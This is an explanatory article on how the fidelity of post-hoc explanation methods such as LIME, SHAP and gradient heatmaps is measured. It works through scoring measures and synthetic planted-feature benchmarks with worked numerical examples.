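# Measuring the fidelity and other qualities of post-hoc explanations

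## What post-hoc explainers produce and what fidelity means

A post-hoc explainer is a method that describes how an already trained machine-learning model, called the underlying model, produces its outputs. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned numerical weights. Nobody can tell from those weights why one applicant got a low score. An explainer takes the network and the application and returns something short enough to read, such as a list of the applicant's details with a number beside each for how much it mattered to the score. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately the explainer's description reflects what the underlying model does.

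Fidelity needs checking because the description comes from a separate method, which can get the model wrong. A bank that trusts a wrong description may keep a network that discriminates, or throw out one that works. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

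Some models need no explainer. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features (is income above 30,000? has the applicant defaulted before?) until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If the tree is small, a reader can understand all of it, and the tree is then what *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) calls a global explanation, one that covers every prediction the model makes. If the tree is too large for that but not too deep, the reader can still follow the path one applicant takes to a leaf, which is a local explanation.

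Post-hoc explanations can also be global or local. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, give two examples: a simple "student" model that imitates a deep network on every input is global, and a heatmap over a single photograph is local. They argue that a readable model's explanation has complete fidelity because it is the model itself, whereas a post-hoc explanation never has full fidelity. That is a safe assumption for a large network, though a student could happen to reproduce a simple model exactly.

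The scope a person needs depends on their purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that scientists and people looking for bias want the global pattern, while someone who must justify a particular refusal wants the local reason. Engineers accept imperfect explanations because complex models often predict better than readable ones, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Another reason is that the model sometimes belongs to a different company, and outsiders can only send it inputs and read the outputs.

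### How the common explainers work

Most popular explainers are local, and most return a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting some words from a document, and records the underlying model's output on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It returns the linear model's coefficients. A simple model fitted to imitate the underlying one, either near one input or everywhere, is called a surrogate. The deliberate changes to the input are called perturbations.

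SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The features are the players, and a feature's share is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The shares φ₁ to φₙ, plus a constant φ₀ that is the same for all inputs, add up exactly to the model's output: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ. If φ₀ is 0.30 and the output for an applicant is 0.72, the shares of the applicant's features add up to 0.42. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, so the common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the shares from a sample of combinations.

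Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. The plain version computes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output would change if the feature rose slightly. Gradient×Input multiplies this derivative by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients accumulates the derivatives along a path from a neutral starting input, such as a black image, to the real one. All of these methods return one number per feature, or one per pixel for a photograph, usually shown as a heatmap.

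Rule-based explainers return conditions on the input. Anchors, a local method, looks for a rule such as "income above 40,000 and no past default" under which the model's output mostly stays the same. The rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same label as the input being explained. Other methods produce a global surrogate by fitting a decision tree to the model's outputs.

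These differences in form affect what an evaluator can test. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an Anchors rule specifies which inputs it covers, while a LIME explanation often doesn't specify the region where it holds. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes surrogates, whose predictions an evaluator can compare with the model's, from lists of attributions, which predict nothing by themselves.

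### Fidelity and plausibility

Subhash and colleagues define fidelity as how well an explanation captures the model's true decision-making process. They also warn that researchers use terms inconsistently, so the same property is called robustness in one paper and stability or even fidelity in another. Anyone reading an evaluation therefore has to check the formula used for each term.

Fidelity is also used in a weaker sense, in which a surrogate has high fidelity if it gives the same outputs as the model. A surrogate can do this while relying on a different feature. If income and postcode are correlated in the data, a surrogate that tests postcode may match, for nearly every applicant, the output of a network that uses income. Fidelity also depends on the choice of inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an explanation of an animal recogniser that ignores marsupials, which loses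 little fidelity in North America but a good deal in Australia. A fidelity score therefore applies to a particular combination of explainer, model and population of inputs, and it may not hold for a new population.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and it need not have any connection to the model. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and an explainer's heatmap highlights the grass behind the animal, the heatmap alone doesn't show whether the explainer or the network is at fault. The network may recognize the dog by its head and legs, in which case the explainer has marked the wrong pixels. Or the explainer may be right, and the network has learned that dogs tend to stand on grass, so it will fail on a dog on a sofa.

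| | Heatmap on the dog | Heatmap on the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the dog | true explanation of a good model | bad explanation of a good model |
| Model uses the grass | bad explanation of a bad model | true explanation of a bad model |

A viewer can see which column applies but not which row. Dembinsky and colleagues, who describe this ambiguity, reckon that someone who judges by appearance reaches the right conclusion in only one of the four cases. They consider it worse to gain trust in a flawed model than to lose trust in a working one. That makes the lower left cell the dangerous one, because nothing there looks odd enough to prompt a second check. Developers who inspect their own systems are also prone to see what they hoped to see.

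### Fidelity and accuracy in the rule-extraction work of the 1990s

Fidelity is also separate from accuracy, a distinction researchers had to face early, in 1990s work on rule extraction, which turned trained neural networks into readable if-then rules or trees. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, reviewed these methods on the premise that neural networks might not realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Their framework became the standard one, and Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, sets out its four criteria. Fidelity is how well the rules mimic the network, and accuracy is how well they classify new cases. Consistency is whether rules from different training sessions give the same classifications, and comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

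*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) reported fidelity alongside accuracy and comprehensibility for its algorithm, TREPAN. TREPAN generates artificial inputs, labels them with the network, and grows a decision tree from the results. At each step it extends the branch with the most fidelity to gain, calculated as the share of inputs that reach the branch times the share of those on which the tree and network still differ. Fidelity was the percentage of test inputs on which the finished tree and the network gave the same label. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), explains that fidelity had to be measured on test inputs because TREPAN had not seen them, which made the estimate unbiased, and because they came from the real data, so common cases counted for more than rare ones.

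On records of 303 heart patients, the network diagnosed 84.5% correctly and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. There were only two possible diagnoses, so when they disagreed, exactly one was right. The tree was therefore right and the network wrong for about 1.6% of patients, and the reverse was true for about 4.3%. In a second dataset, the task was to recognise promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins). There the tree had an accuracy of 87.6% and a fidelity of 85.7%, so it gave the correct answer more often than it gave the same answer as the network.

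Zhou showed that this tension is unavoidable, because whenever the network gets an input wrong, rules that reproduce the mistake lose accuracy and rules that correct it lose fidelity. He argued that the choice between the two should depend on what the rules are for. Someone who wants a readable replacement for the network should judge the rules by accuracy alone, while someone who wants to understand the network should judge them by fidelity alone. In the second case, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign because they hide its errors. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020), Bewley applies the argument to present-day explainers and complains that many researchers still score their methods on an improvised mixture of accuracy and fidelity. The purpose of a post-hoc explainer is understanding, so a good explanation of a wrong output has to show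 how the model went wrong.

The list of criteria changed over time. In *The Truth is in There* (2004), Johansson, König and Niklasson cite a 1999 version that omits consistency and adds scalability to large networks and generality across types of network. They report that most researchers tested only comprehensibility, fidelity and accuracy.

### Why explainers need evaluating

Different explainers often give different answers for the same model and the same input. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran more than one on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They considered results to conflict when the top features differed, or their order, or their sign. Different numbers alone did not count, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP share are different quantities. One data scientist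 had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers used these interviews to build six measures of agreement. The simplest is the fraction of the k most important features that two explanations share, and stricter versions also require the same rank or the same sign. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and the four gradient methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored large patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

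Disagreement between explainers does not show which one is wrong, or even that either is wrong. Suppose a model adds twice a feature's value to its score, and that value is −3 for one input. The gradient for the feature is +2, which is the effect on the score of raising the feature by one unit. Gradient×Input is −6, which is what the feature contributes to this score compared with a value of zero. Both are correct, but a user who reads both as "importance" will see a contradiction.

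Agreement between explainers doesn't show that they are right either. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in each pair use closely related calculations and would probably share faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the underlying model partly to make explainers agree. That may spare users some confusion, but the explainers could still be wrong. When explainers disagree, users have little basis for choosing between them. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with explainers, and in 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

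### Automatic measures, simple tasks and real tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users carry out a real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the experimenter checks whether their diagnoses improve. An important baseline is explanations written by people for the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence and costs the most.

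Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or work out what change to the input would produce a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a formally defined score, such as a model's sparsity. It is cheap, but the score is only a stand-in for what people can do with the explanation, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think this method is most appropriate when human experiments have already validated the stand-in.

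Fidelity fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The number of nodes in a tree is a proxy for how readable people would judge the tree to be, and researchers could collect those judgements directly. They cannot do the same for fidelity, because people looking at a heatmap cannot tell whether it matches the model. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore assign human studies to comprehensibility and automatic measures to fidelity. An automatic measure of fidelity still needs something to compare the explanation with, which has to come from the model's behaviour or from knowledge of how the model works.

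## Scoring an explanation against a known right answer

The simplest way to check an explainer is to test it on a model that people already understand. Suppose a bank computes a credit score with the formula s(x) = 40x₁ + 20x₂ + 10x₃ + 0x₄, where each feature is 1 if some fact is true of the applicant and 0 if it isn't. An applicant with all four features, x = (1, 1, 1, 1), scores 70. Changing the first feature to 0 lowers the score by 40 points, changing the second lowers it by 20, changing the third lowers it by 10, and changing the fourth has no effect. If 0 is the baseline, the value that stands in for a removed feature, then the right explanation of this score is (40, 20, 10, 0). A known right answer like this is a reference explanation, which most papers call the ground truth. Evaluators obtain one by planting important features in artificial data or by taking it from the model itself.

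Now suppose two explainers return these accounts of the 70 points:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 50 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Explanation B | 40 | 14 | 16 | 0 |

A ranks the features in the right order, but it overstates the first by 10 points and gives the second little more than half its true value. B gets the first feature exactly right and is off by only 6 points on each of the next two, which is enough to reverse their order.

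### Order and magnitude

Top-k agreement is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common. It is the simplest of the measures Krishna and colleagues built to compare explainers. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for benchmarking explainers, uses it to compare an explanation with a reference explanation. With k = 2, A's top two features are the right pair, so it scores 1, while B's are features 1 and 3, so it scores 0.5. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) uses a stricter variant, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. B shares one feature out of three, so it scores 0.33.

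Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole ordering. For n features without ties, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. A scores 1.0. In B, two adjacent features are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Other rank measures count pairs of features. B has five of the six pairs in the right order, so its pairwise rank agreement is 5/6, or 0.83. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of wrong pairs from the number of right ones before dividing by the total, which gives 0.67. Because these formulas score the same swap differently, rank scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

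Cosine similarity takes magnitudes into account. It treats each explanation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature and measures how similar the arrows' directions are. The evaluator multiplies the two explanations feature by feature, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. That gives 2310/(45.8 × 52.0) = 0.970 for A and 2040/(45.8 × 45.3) = 0.983 for B.

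The similarity score, also called histogram intersection, is easier to interpret. The evaluator rescales each explanation to add up to 1, takes the smaller of the two values for each feature, and adds up these smaller values. A gets (40 + 11 + 9 + 0)/70 = 0.857 because 10 of its 70 points are in the wrong place. B gets 0.914 because only 6 of its points are in the wrong place.

| Measure | A | B | What it ignores |
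|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 agreement | 1 | 0.5 | magnitude, and order within the top two |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 | magnitude |
| Cosine similarity | 0.970 | 0.983 | overall scale |
| Similarity score | 0.857 | 0.914 | overall scale |

The choice of measure therefore determines which explainer scores highest. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, warns that results are highly sensitive to this choice, which researchers have given little attention. The paper favours rank correlation for tabular data, because users usually see the features sorted by importance, and suggests that cosine similarity may suit text and images better. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) adds that ranks allow comparisons between explainers whose importance values mean different things.

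Rank correlation also has a weakness: it treats every swap of neighbouring features alike. If the second and third features were worth 15.1 and 14.9 points, an explanation that swapped them would be nearly perfect but still score 0.8. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) uses weighted versions of Spearman's and Kendall's measures that account for the sizes of the attributions. In the bank's case, the choice of explanation could depend on its purpose. A is better for telling an applicant the two main reasons for a score, and B is better for an analyst who wants to know how many points each fact is worth.

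### Explanations that only select features

Some explanations, such as a rule that lists the relevant conditions, have no numbers to compare. Evaluators score them by precision, the share of the selected features that belong to the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's features that the explanation selected. (For an Anchors rule, precision has a different meaning and is a share of inputs.) The bank's model uses features 1, 2 and 3, so an explanation that selects 1 and 2 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, while one that selects all four features has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1.

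The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). The explanation that selects every feature scores 0.86 and the other scores 0.80, even though selecting every feature requires no knowledge of the model. Precision and recall are therefore more informative separately when most features matter.

### Measures for heatmaps

A heatmap is also a list of numbers, one per pixel, but its pixels have positions, and often only a few of them matter. Evaluators have borrowed measures for heatmaps from eye-tracking research, in which a map predicts where people will look in a photograph and the right answer is where they did look. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues analysed eight of these measures, including the similarity score, in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016).

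Area under the curve (AUC) needs a reference that marks each pixel as important or unimportant. The evaluator sets a threshold, treats every pixel above it as highlighted, and records the share of important pixels and the share of unimportant pixels that are highlighted. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of one share against the other, and the area under it is the score. This score equals the probability that a random important pixel has a higher value than a random unimportant one, so a perfect map scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Because AUC depends only on the order of the values, a map with faint noise all over the background keeps a high score as long as the important pixels are brighter.

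AUC also works on tabular features if the evaluator first marks the top k features as important. *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) did this with k = 10 for two explainers of models that rank search results. Both explainers got an AUC of 0.6, but they scored 0.84 and 0.89 on a measure based on straight-line distance to the reference.

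Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats the two maps as probability distributions and measures how much information is lost when the explanation replaces the reference. It is Σ rᵢ log(rᵢ/eᵢ), where rᵢ and eᵢ are the rescaled values in the reference and the explanation, and 0 is a perfect match. With natural logarithms, A gets 0.058 and B gets 0.035, so B again scores better. KL divergence penalizes omissions heavily. An explanation of (45, 25, 0, 0) has the same similarity score as A, 0.857, but its divergence is infinite because it assigns zero to a feature worth 10 points. Programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the size of the penalty then depends on that constant.

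Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of importance moved times the distance it travels. It is the only one of the eight measures that accounts for distance. Suppose the one important pixel is at the left end of a row. A map that marks the pixel next to it and a map that marks the far end both have a similarity score of 0, but the first map has a much smaller earth mover's distance. The measure makes little sense for a table of applicants, because there is no natural distance between income and postcode.

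To see how the measures treat omissions, Bylinskii and colleagues blanked out a random quarter of the bright pixels in correct maps. They expressed each loss as a share of the gap between the best possible score and the score of a map with the same value everywhere. Earth mover's distance worsened by 2% of the gap, because some brightness nearly always remained nearby. AUC fell by 17% and the similarity score by 33%. KL divergence worsened by 122%, so a map that was three-quarters complete scored worse than the uniform map.

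Differences like these change the rankings of real explainers. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, scored 13 explainers on images of simple shapes over a striped background. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, came first by earth mover's distance and seventh by similarity score. The researchers attribute the gap to faint noise in areas that should have been blank, which affects the similarity score much more. On images with thousands of different backgrounds, which they think the model had learned to ignore, guided backpropagation came first on both measures.

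Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, found a bigger reversal on silhouettes of artificial birds. Of six explainers, LIME ranked last by similarity score (0.293) but first by both AUC (0.932) and KL divergence. Integrated Gradients tied for first by similarity score (0.380), but its AUC was 0.510, about the same as guessing. LIME scored whole patches of the image, which separated the bird from the background well but divided importance badly among the bird's parts. The AUC measured only the separation from the background.

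### Choices that change the result

Before applying any of these formulas, evaluators make decisions that papers may mention only in passing, such as whether to drop the signs of the weights. Suppose the third weight in the bank's formula were −30 instead of 10, making the reference (40, 20, −30, 0). *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* ranks features by absolute value, which would make the third feature the second most important. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, define the top k as the k largest signed values, which would put the third feature last, behind a feature the model never uses.

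Dropping signs can also hide a serious mistake. The explanation (40, 20, 30, 0) presents the third feature as a reason for a high score when it is a reason for a low one. It scores perfectly on every measure above when absolute values are used, but its cosine similarity is only 0.38 when the signs are kept. The similarity score and KL divergence work only on nonnegative values, so using them means dropping the signs or scoring positive and negative features separately.

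Doubling every number in A leaves its cosine similarity unchanged but greatly increases its straight-line distance from the reference. If the evaluator first scales each explanation and the reference to length 1, the squared distance becomes 2 − 2 × cosine, and the two measures always give the same ranking. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) points out this equivalence for methods that attribute outputs to training examples. It also notes that cosine similarity is more demanding than Pearson correlation, which ignores any constant added to all the values. For example, the explanation (50, 30, 20, 10) has a perfect Pearson correlation with the bank's reference, even though it credits the unused feature with 10 points.

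The choice of k can determine whether two explanations get different scores. A and B score differently only at k = 2, and both score 1 at k = 1, 3 or 4. Averaging over all four values gives a score of 1 for A and 0.875 for B. This makes the choice of k less arbitrary, but it also gives less weight to the one error that top-k agreement can detect.

Most papers then average the scores over inputs, but the mean can be far from almost every individual score. Integrated Gradients had a mean score of 0.380 on the bird silhouettes, with a standard deviation of 0.430. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a spread that large requires at least two-thirds of the images to have scored below 0.2 or above 0.8. The explainer evidently did very well on some images and failed on others, and a user would want to know which images those were.

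An average score can also hide poor explanations for one group. If an explainer scores 0.9 for the 80% of applicants who are men and 0.4 for the 20% who are women, its average is 0.8. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital where doctors can see from accurate explanations that a model relies on irrelevant features for male patients, but inaccurate explanations hide the same problem for female patients. The doctors would then wrongly trust the model more for women. In their experiments, gaps between groups were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear.

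### Random and trivial explanations

B's top-2 agreement of 0.5 is no better than chance, because two features drawn at random from four will include, on average, one of the right two. In general, a random explanation's expected top-k agreement is k/n, where n is the number of features. The chance level is 0 for rank correlation and 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement. For the similarity score, a useful baseline is an explanation that divides the 70 points equally, which scores 0.643. A's score of 0.857 is 60% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score and B's 0.914 is 76% of the way, a wider gap than between the raw scores.

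The random explainer in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark changes how to interpret their other results. On a credit dataset with 23 features, they compared explanations of a logistic regression (a linear model whose output is passed through a curve to give a probability) with the model's weights. SHAP scored 0.603 on pairwise rank agreement, against 0.500 for the random explainer, and 0.195 against 0.149 on top-k agreement. On the share of top features in exactly the right position, SHAP scored 0.029, which was worse than the random explainer's 0.046.

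These scores are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear, because they compare its output with the model's weights. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution, which also depends on the applicant's feature values. The plain gradient scored a perfect 1.000 because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its weights.

The random score can also help check an evaluation's settings. Agarwal and colleagues describe their top-k agreement as an average over all possible values of k. For a random ranking of 23 features, that average would be about 0.52. They report 0.149, which is close to the average over only the first six values.

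Randomness is a low bar for images, because a fixed map that never consults the model can do much better. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and people tend to look there. Bylinskii and colleagues tested a map that is bright in the centre and identical for every photograph. They compared it with a uniform map and with a map of where one real person looked, using the gaze of other viewers as the right answer:

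| Map | Similarity score (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Earth mover's distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's gaze | 0.38 | 0.80 | 6.19 | 3.48 |
| Bright centre | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.24 | 3.72 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.09 | 6.35 |

The centre map beat the real viewer on two measures and nearly matched them on the other two. The viewer's map did badly on KL divergence because one person looks at only a few places, so the rest of the map is zero. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that some gaze-prediction models gained a lot of AUC by brightening the centre of their maps or cutting off the borders. An explainer could get the same undeserved credit wherever the reference usually lies in the middle of the image. One remedy is shuffled AUC, which draws its unimportant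 pixels from places that were important in other images, and the centre map's score fell to 0.51 on that measure.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared nine real explainers with three such dummies: a random map, a centred blob, and an edge filter that traces the outlines in the image. The edge filter is a particularly useful comparison because its maps follow the object closely enough to look convincing but don't depend on the model. Scores depend heavily on the image, so *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) recommends comparing each explainer with a baseline on each image, using a paired statistical test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This can show whether the explainer beats the baseline consistently or has a higher average only because of a few easy images.

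## Planting the important features in synthetic data

The bank's credit score was easy to explain because a person wrote the formula. A trained network has no handwritten formula, but an evaluator can write the rule that labels its training data. The evaluator invents the applicants and decides which of their features determine the label. If a model trained on these data learns the rule, a good explainer should identify those planted features.

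For example, an evaluator might choose four features with values between 0 and 1 and the rule "the label is 1 if 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ is above 3.5, and 0 otherwise", which leaves x₄ unused. The evaluator draws 10,000 random inputs, labels them with the rule, trains a network on 8,000 of them and measures its accuracy on the other 2,000. If the network predicts these held-out labels well, the evaluator runs each explainer on the same 2,000 inputs and compares the explanations with a reference, which can list only the planted features or also include their weights.

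The accuracy a model needs depends on how noisy the labels are. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) uses a dataset in which the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U), where U = x₁x₂ and both features follow a standard normal distribution. U is often close to 0, which makes the label nearly a coin toss. Even a model that used the exact formula would be right only about 63% of the time, so 60% accuracy would be good here but poor for the noiseless rule above.

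A reader can judge whether the model learned the planted rule only if the paper gives that rule. Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, reports the model's accuracy before scoring any explainer, which is good practice. For one of the targets, a customer's annual purchases, the model accounted for only 56% of the variance in the test data. Massi considers that sufficient and compares the explanations with the planted connections. But the paper leaves out the generating formulas, so a reader cannot tell whether the other 44% is noise or a relationship the model failed to learn.

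### From weighted sums to switching rules

Cortez and Embrechts were among the first to test an explainer this way, in *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining models* (2013). As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe the test, Cortez and Embrechts generated 1,000 inputs with four features each and labeled each input with a weighted sum of its features. They then trained a model to predict the label and used the weights as the reference for judging the explanations.

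Cortez and Embrechts also wrote non-linear rules, for which a single set of weights is a poor guide to feature importance for individual inputs. In one, the label is 1 if 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) is above a threshold. By the weights, x₁ is four times as important as x₃. But the sine curve is flat at the top, so for an input with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.1, lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the sum by 0.00006, while lowering x₃ by 0.01 reduces it by 0.0019, about 30 times as much. The weights describe the rule as a whole, so a local explainer that reports the effect of small changes would correctly rank x₃ above x₁ for this input.

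Later generators let the important features vary from input to input. Akhavan Rahnama describes four datasets from 2018 that became a standard test. In three of them, the same features matter for every input. In the fourth, one set of four features determines the label when a switch feature is near 3, and a different set of four does when it is near −3. Akhavan Rahnama objects that the two groups of inputs meet around 0, where all eight features could count as important. But if each group has the usual standard deviation of 1, only about one input in 740 falls on the wrong side of 0, so the objection affects few scores. Ellinson and colleagues still use datasets from this family in 2026, with a sharp threshold in place of the two groups.

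Tests with planted switches have exposed a fault that prediction accuracy alone doesn't show. Some explainers train two networks together. A selector picks a few features for each input, and a predictor predicts the label from those features, with all others set to 0. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales on cold days, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales on warm days. Temperature matters every day, but the selector can drop it on all warm days because the predictor learns that a temperature of 0 means "warm". The predictions remain accurate even though the explanations for warm days omit temperature.

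Two benchmark suites made such datasets easier to reuse. XAI-Bench, which Liu, Khandagale and colleagues released in 2021, draws features from known probability distributions and lets the user set how strongly they are correlated. An evaluator can therefore calculate exactly how likely each value of a missing feature is, given the others, and from that the exact Shapley values, which explainers such as SHAP can only estimate on real data. Agarwal and colleagues' toolkit, OpenXAI, includes a dataset made of separate clusters of inputs. Each cluster has its own weights and a mask that switches some features off, and features are independent within a cluster. This design is meant to make it hard for a model to be accurate without using the planted features.

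More recent work has mostly added variety. Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* combines 12 kinds of rule, including weighted sums, concentric spheres and interleaved half-circles, into 4,082 datasets with 48 features each. Every input comes with a record of the rule and features that produced its label.

For images, evaluators plant an object or a pattern instead of a table column. One design, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues review in their 2026 framework, pastes objects from one photo collection onto scenes from another and gives each picture two labels, one for the object and one for the scene. Researchers can train a network on each label and check whether the highlighted area moves from the object to the background. An explainer that only traces objects would fail. The drawback is that the test compares two networks and doesn't measure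 how good any one explanation is.

### Thirteen explainers on textured images

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared 13 explainers on images with planted features, aiming to identify those with low fidelity so that researchers could stop using them. They placed simple shapes on three kinds of background: regular stripes, a single wood texture repeated in every image, and textures drawn from a pool of 5,640. They trained the same type of convolutional network on each dataset, and it made nearly perfect predictions on all three. They compared every heatmap with the reference using earth mover's distance (lower is better) and similarity score (higher is better).

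| Explainer | Stripes: distance | Stripes: similarity | Many textures: distance | Many textures: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 (1st) | 0.060 (7th) | 0.019 (1st) | 0.245 (1st) |
| LRP | 0.053 (2nd) | 0.099 (1st) | 0.022 (2nd) | 0.202 (2nd) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 (3rd) | 0.077 (3rd) | 0.030 (3rd) | 0.144 (3rd) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 (6th) | 0.084 (2nd) | 0.256 (7th) | 0.038 (8th) |
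| LIME | 0.460 (11th) | 0.025 (12th) | 0.394 (12th) | 0.015 (13th) |
| RISE | 0.913 (13th) | 0.031 (10th) | 0.302 (9th) | 0.039 (7th) |

The first three methods in the table pass information backwards through the network from the output to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does this by dividing the output among the neurons of each layer according to fixed rules. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

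Like guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM ranked differently on the striped images depending on the measure. It was sixth by distance and second by similarity. But the similarity scores were all low and close together. The gap between first and seventh was 0.039, while guided backpropagation's score had a standard deviation of 0.035 across images. The distances separated the methods much more clearly, with five backward-passing methods between 0.035 and 0.075 and all the others at 0.225 or more.

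Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the backward-passing methods have the highest fidelity, except SmoothGrad, which did poorly throughout. They attribute the weak results of LIME and RISE to the covered images these methods rely on, which look unlike anything in the training data and may produce unusual outputs. This explanation fits RISE's improvement on the varied textures, where the network had probably learned to ignore the background. But they note that covering methods need a lot of tuning, for example of the patch's size and colour, and they ran all 13 explainers with default settings. The comparison is therefore better evidence against the default settings of LIME and RISE than against the methods themselves.

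There is also reason to be cautious about guided backpropagation's win, because the method tends to follow edges and its maps change little when researchers randomise the network's weights. In pictures of plain shapes, a map that follows edges highlights the right place even if it doesn't depend on the network. The 13 methods compared included no edge filter or other dummy explainer, so we can't tell how much of the score came from the images alone.

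### When the model uses something else

All these tests assume that the model uses the features the evaluator planted. High accuracy makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Suppose x₁ is an applicant's income as stated on the form and x₂ is the same income copied from a payslip. The evaluator sets the label from x₁ alone, approving everyone above 30,000, but the trained network uses only x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the network's accuracy is 100% on both the training and held-out data.

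| | x₁ (form) | x₂ (payslip) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted reference | 1 | 0 |
| What the network uses | 0 | 1 |
| Score of an explanation that gives all the importance to this feature | 1 | 0 |

The correct explanation, (0, 1), scores 0 against the reference on top-1 agreement, cosine similarity and the similarity score. An explainer that wrongly named x₁ would score 1 on all three. A network might also give each copy half the weight, and then the correct explanation, (0.5, 0.5), would have a similarity score of 0.5.

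The accuracy check helps only if the copy is imperfect, and even then it doesn't always help. If the two incomes followed a joint normal distribution centred on the threshold with a correlation of 0.9, a network that ignored x₁ would classify 86% of applicants correctly, which might make an evaluator suspicious. With a correlation of 0.99, it would classify 95.5% correctly, and many evaluators would accept that.

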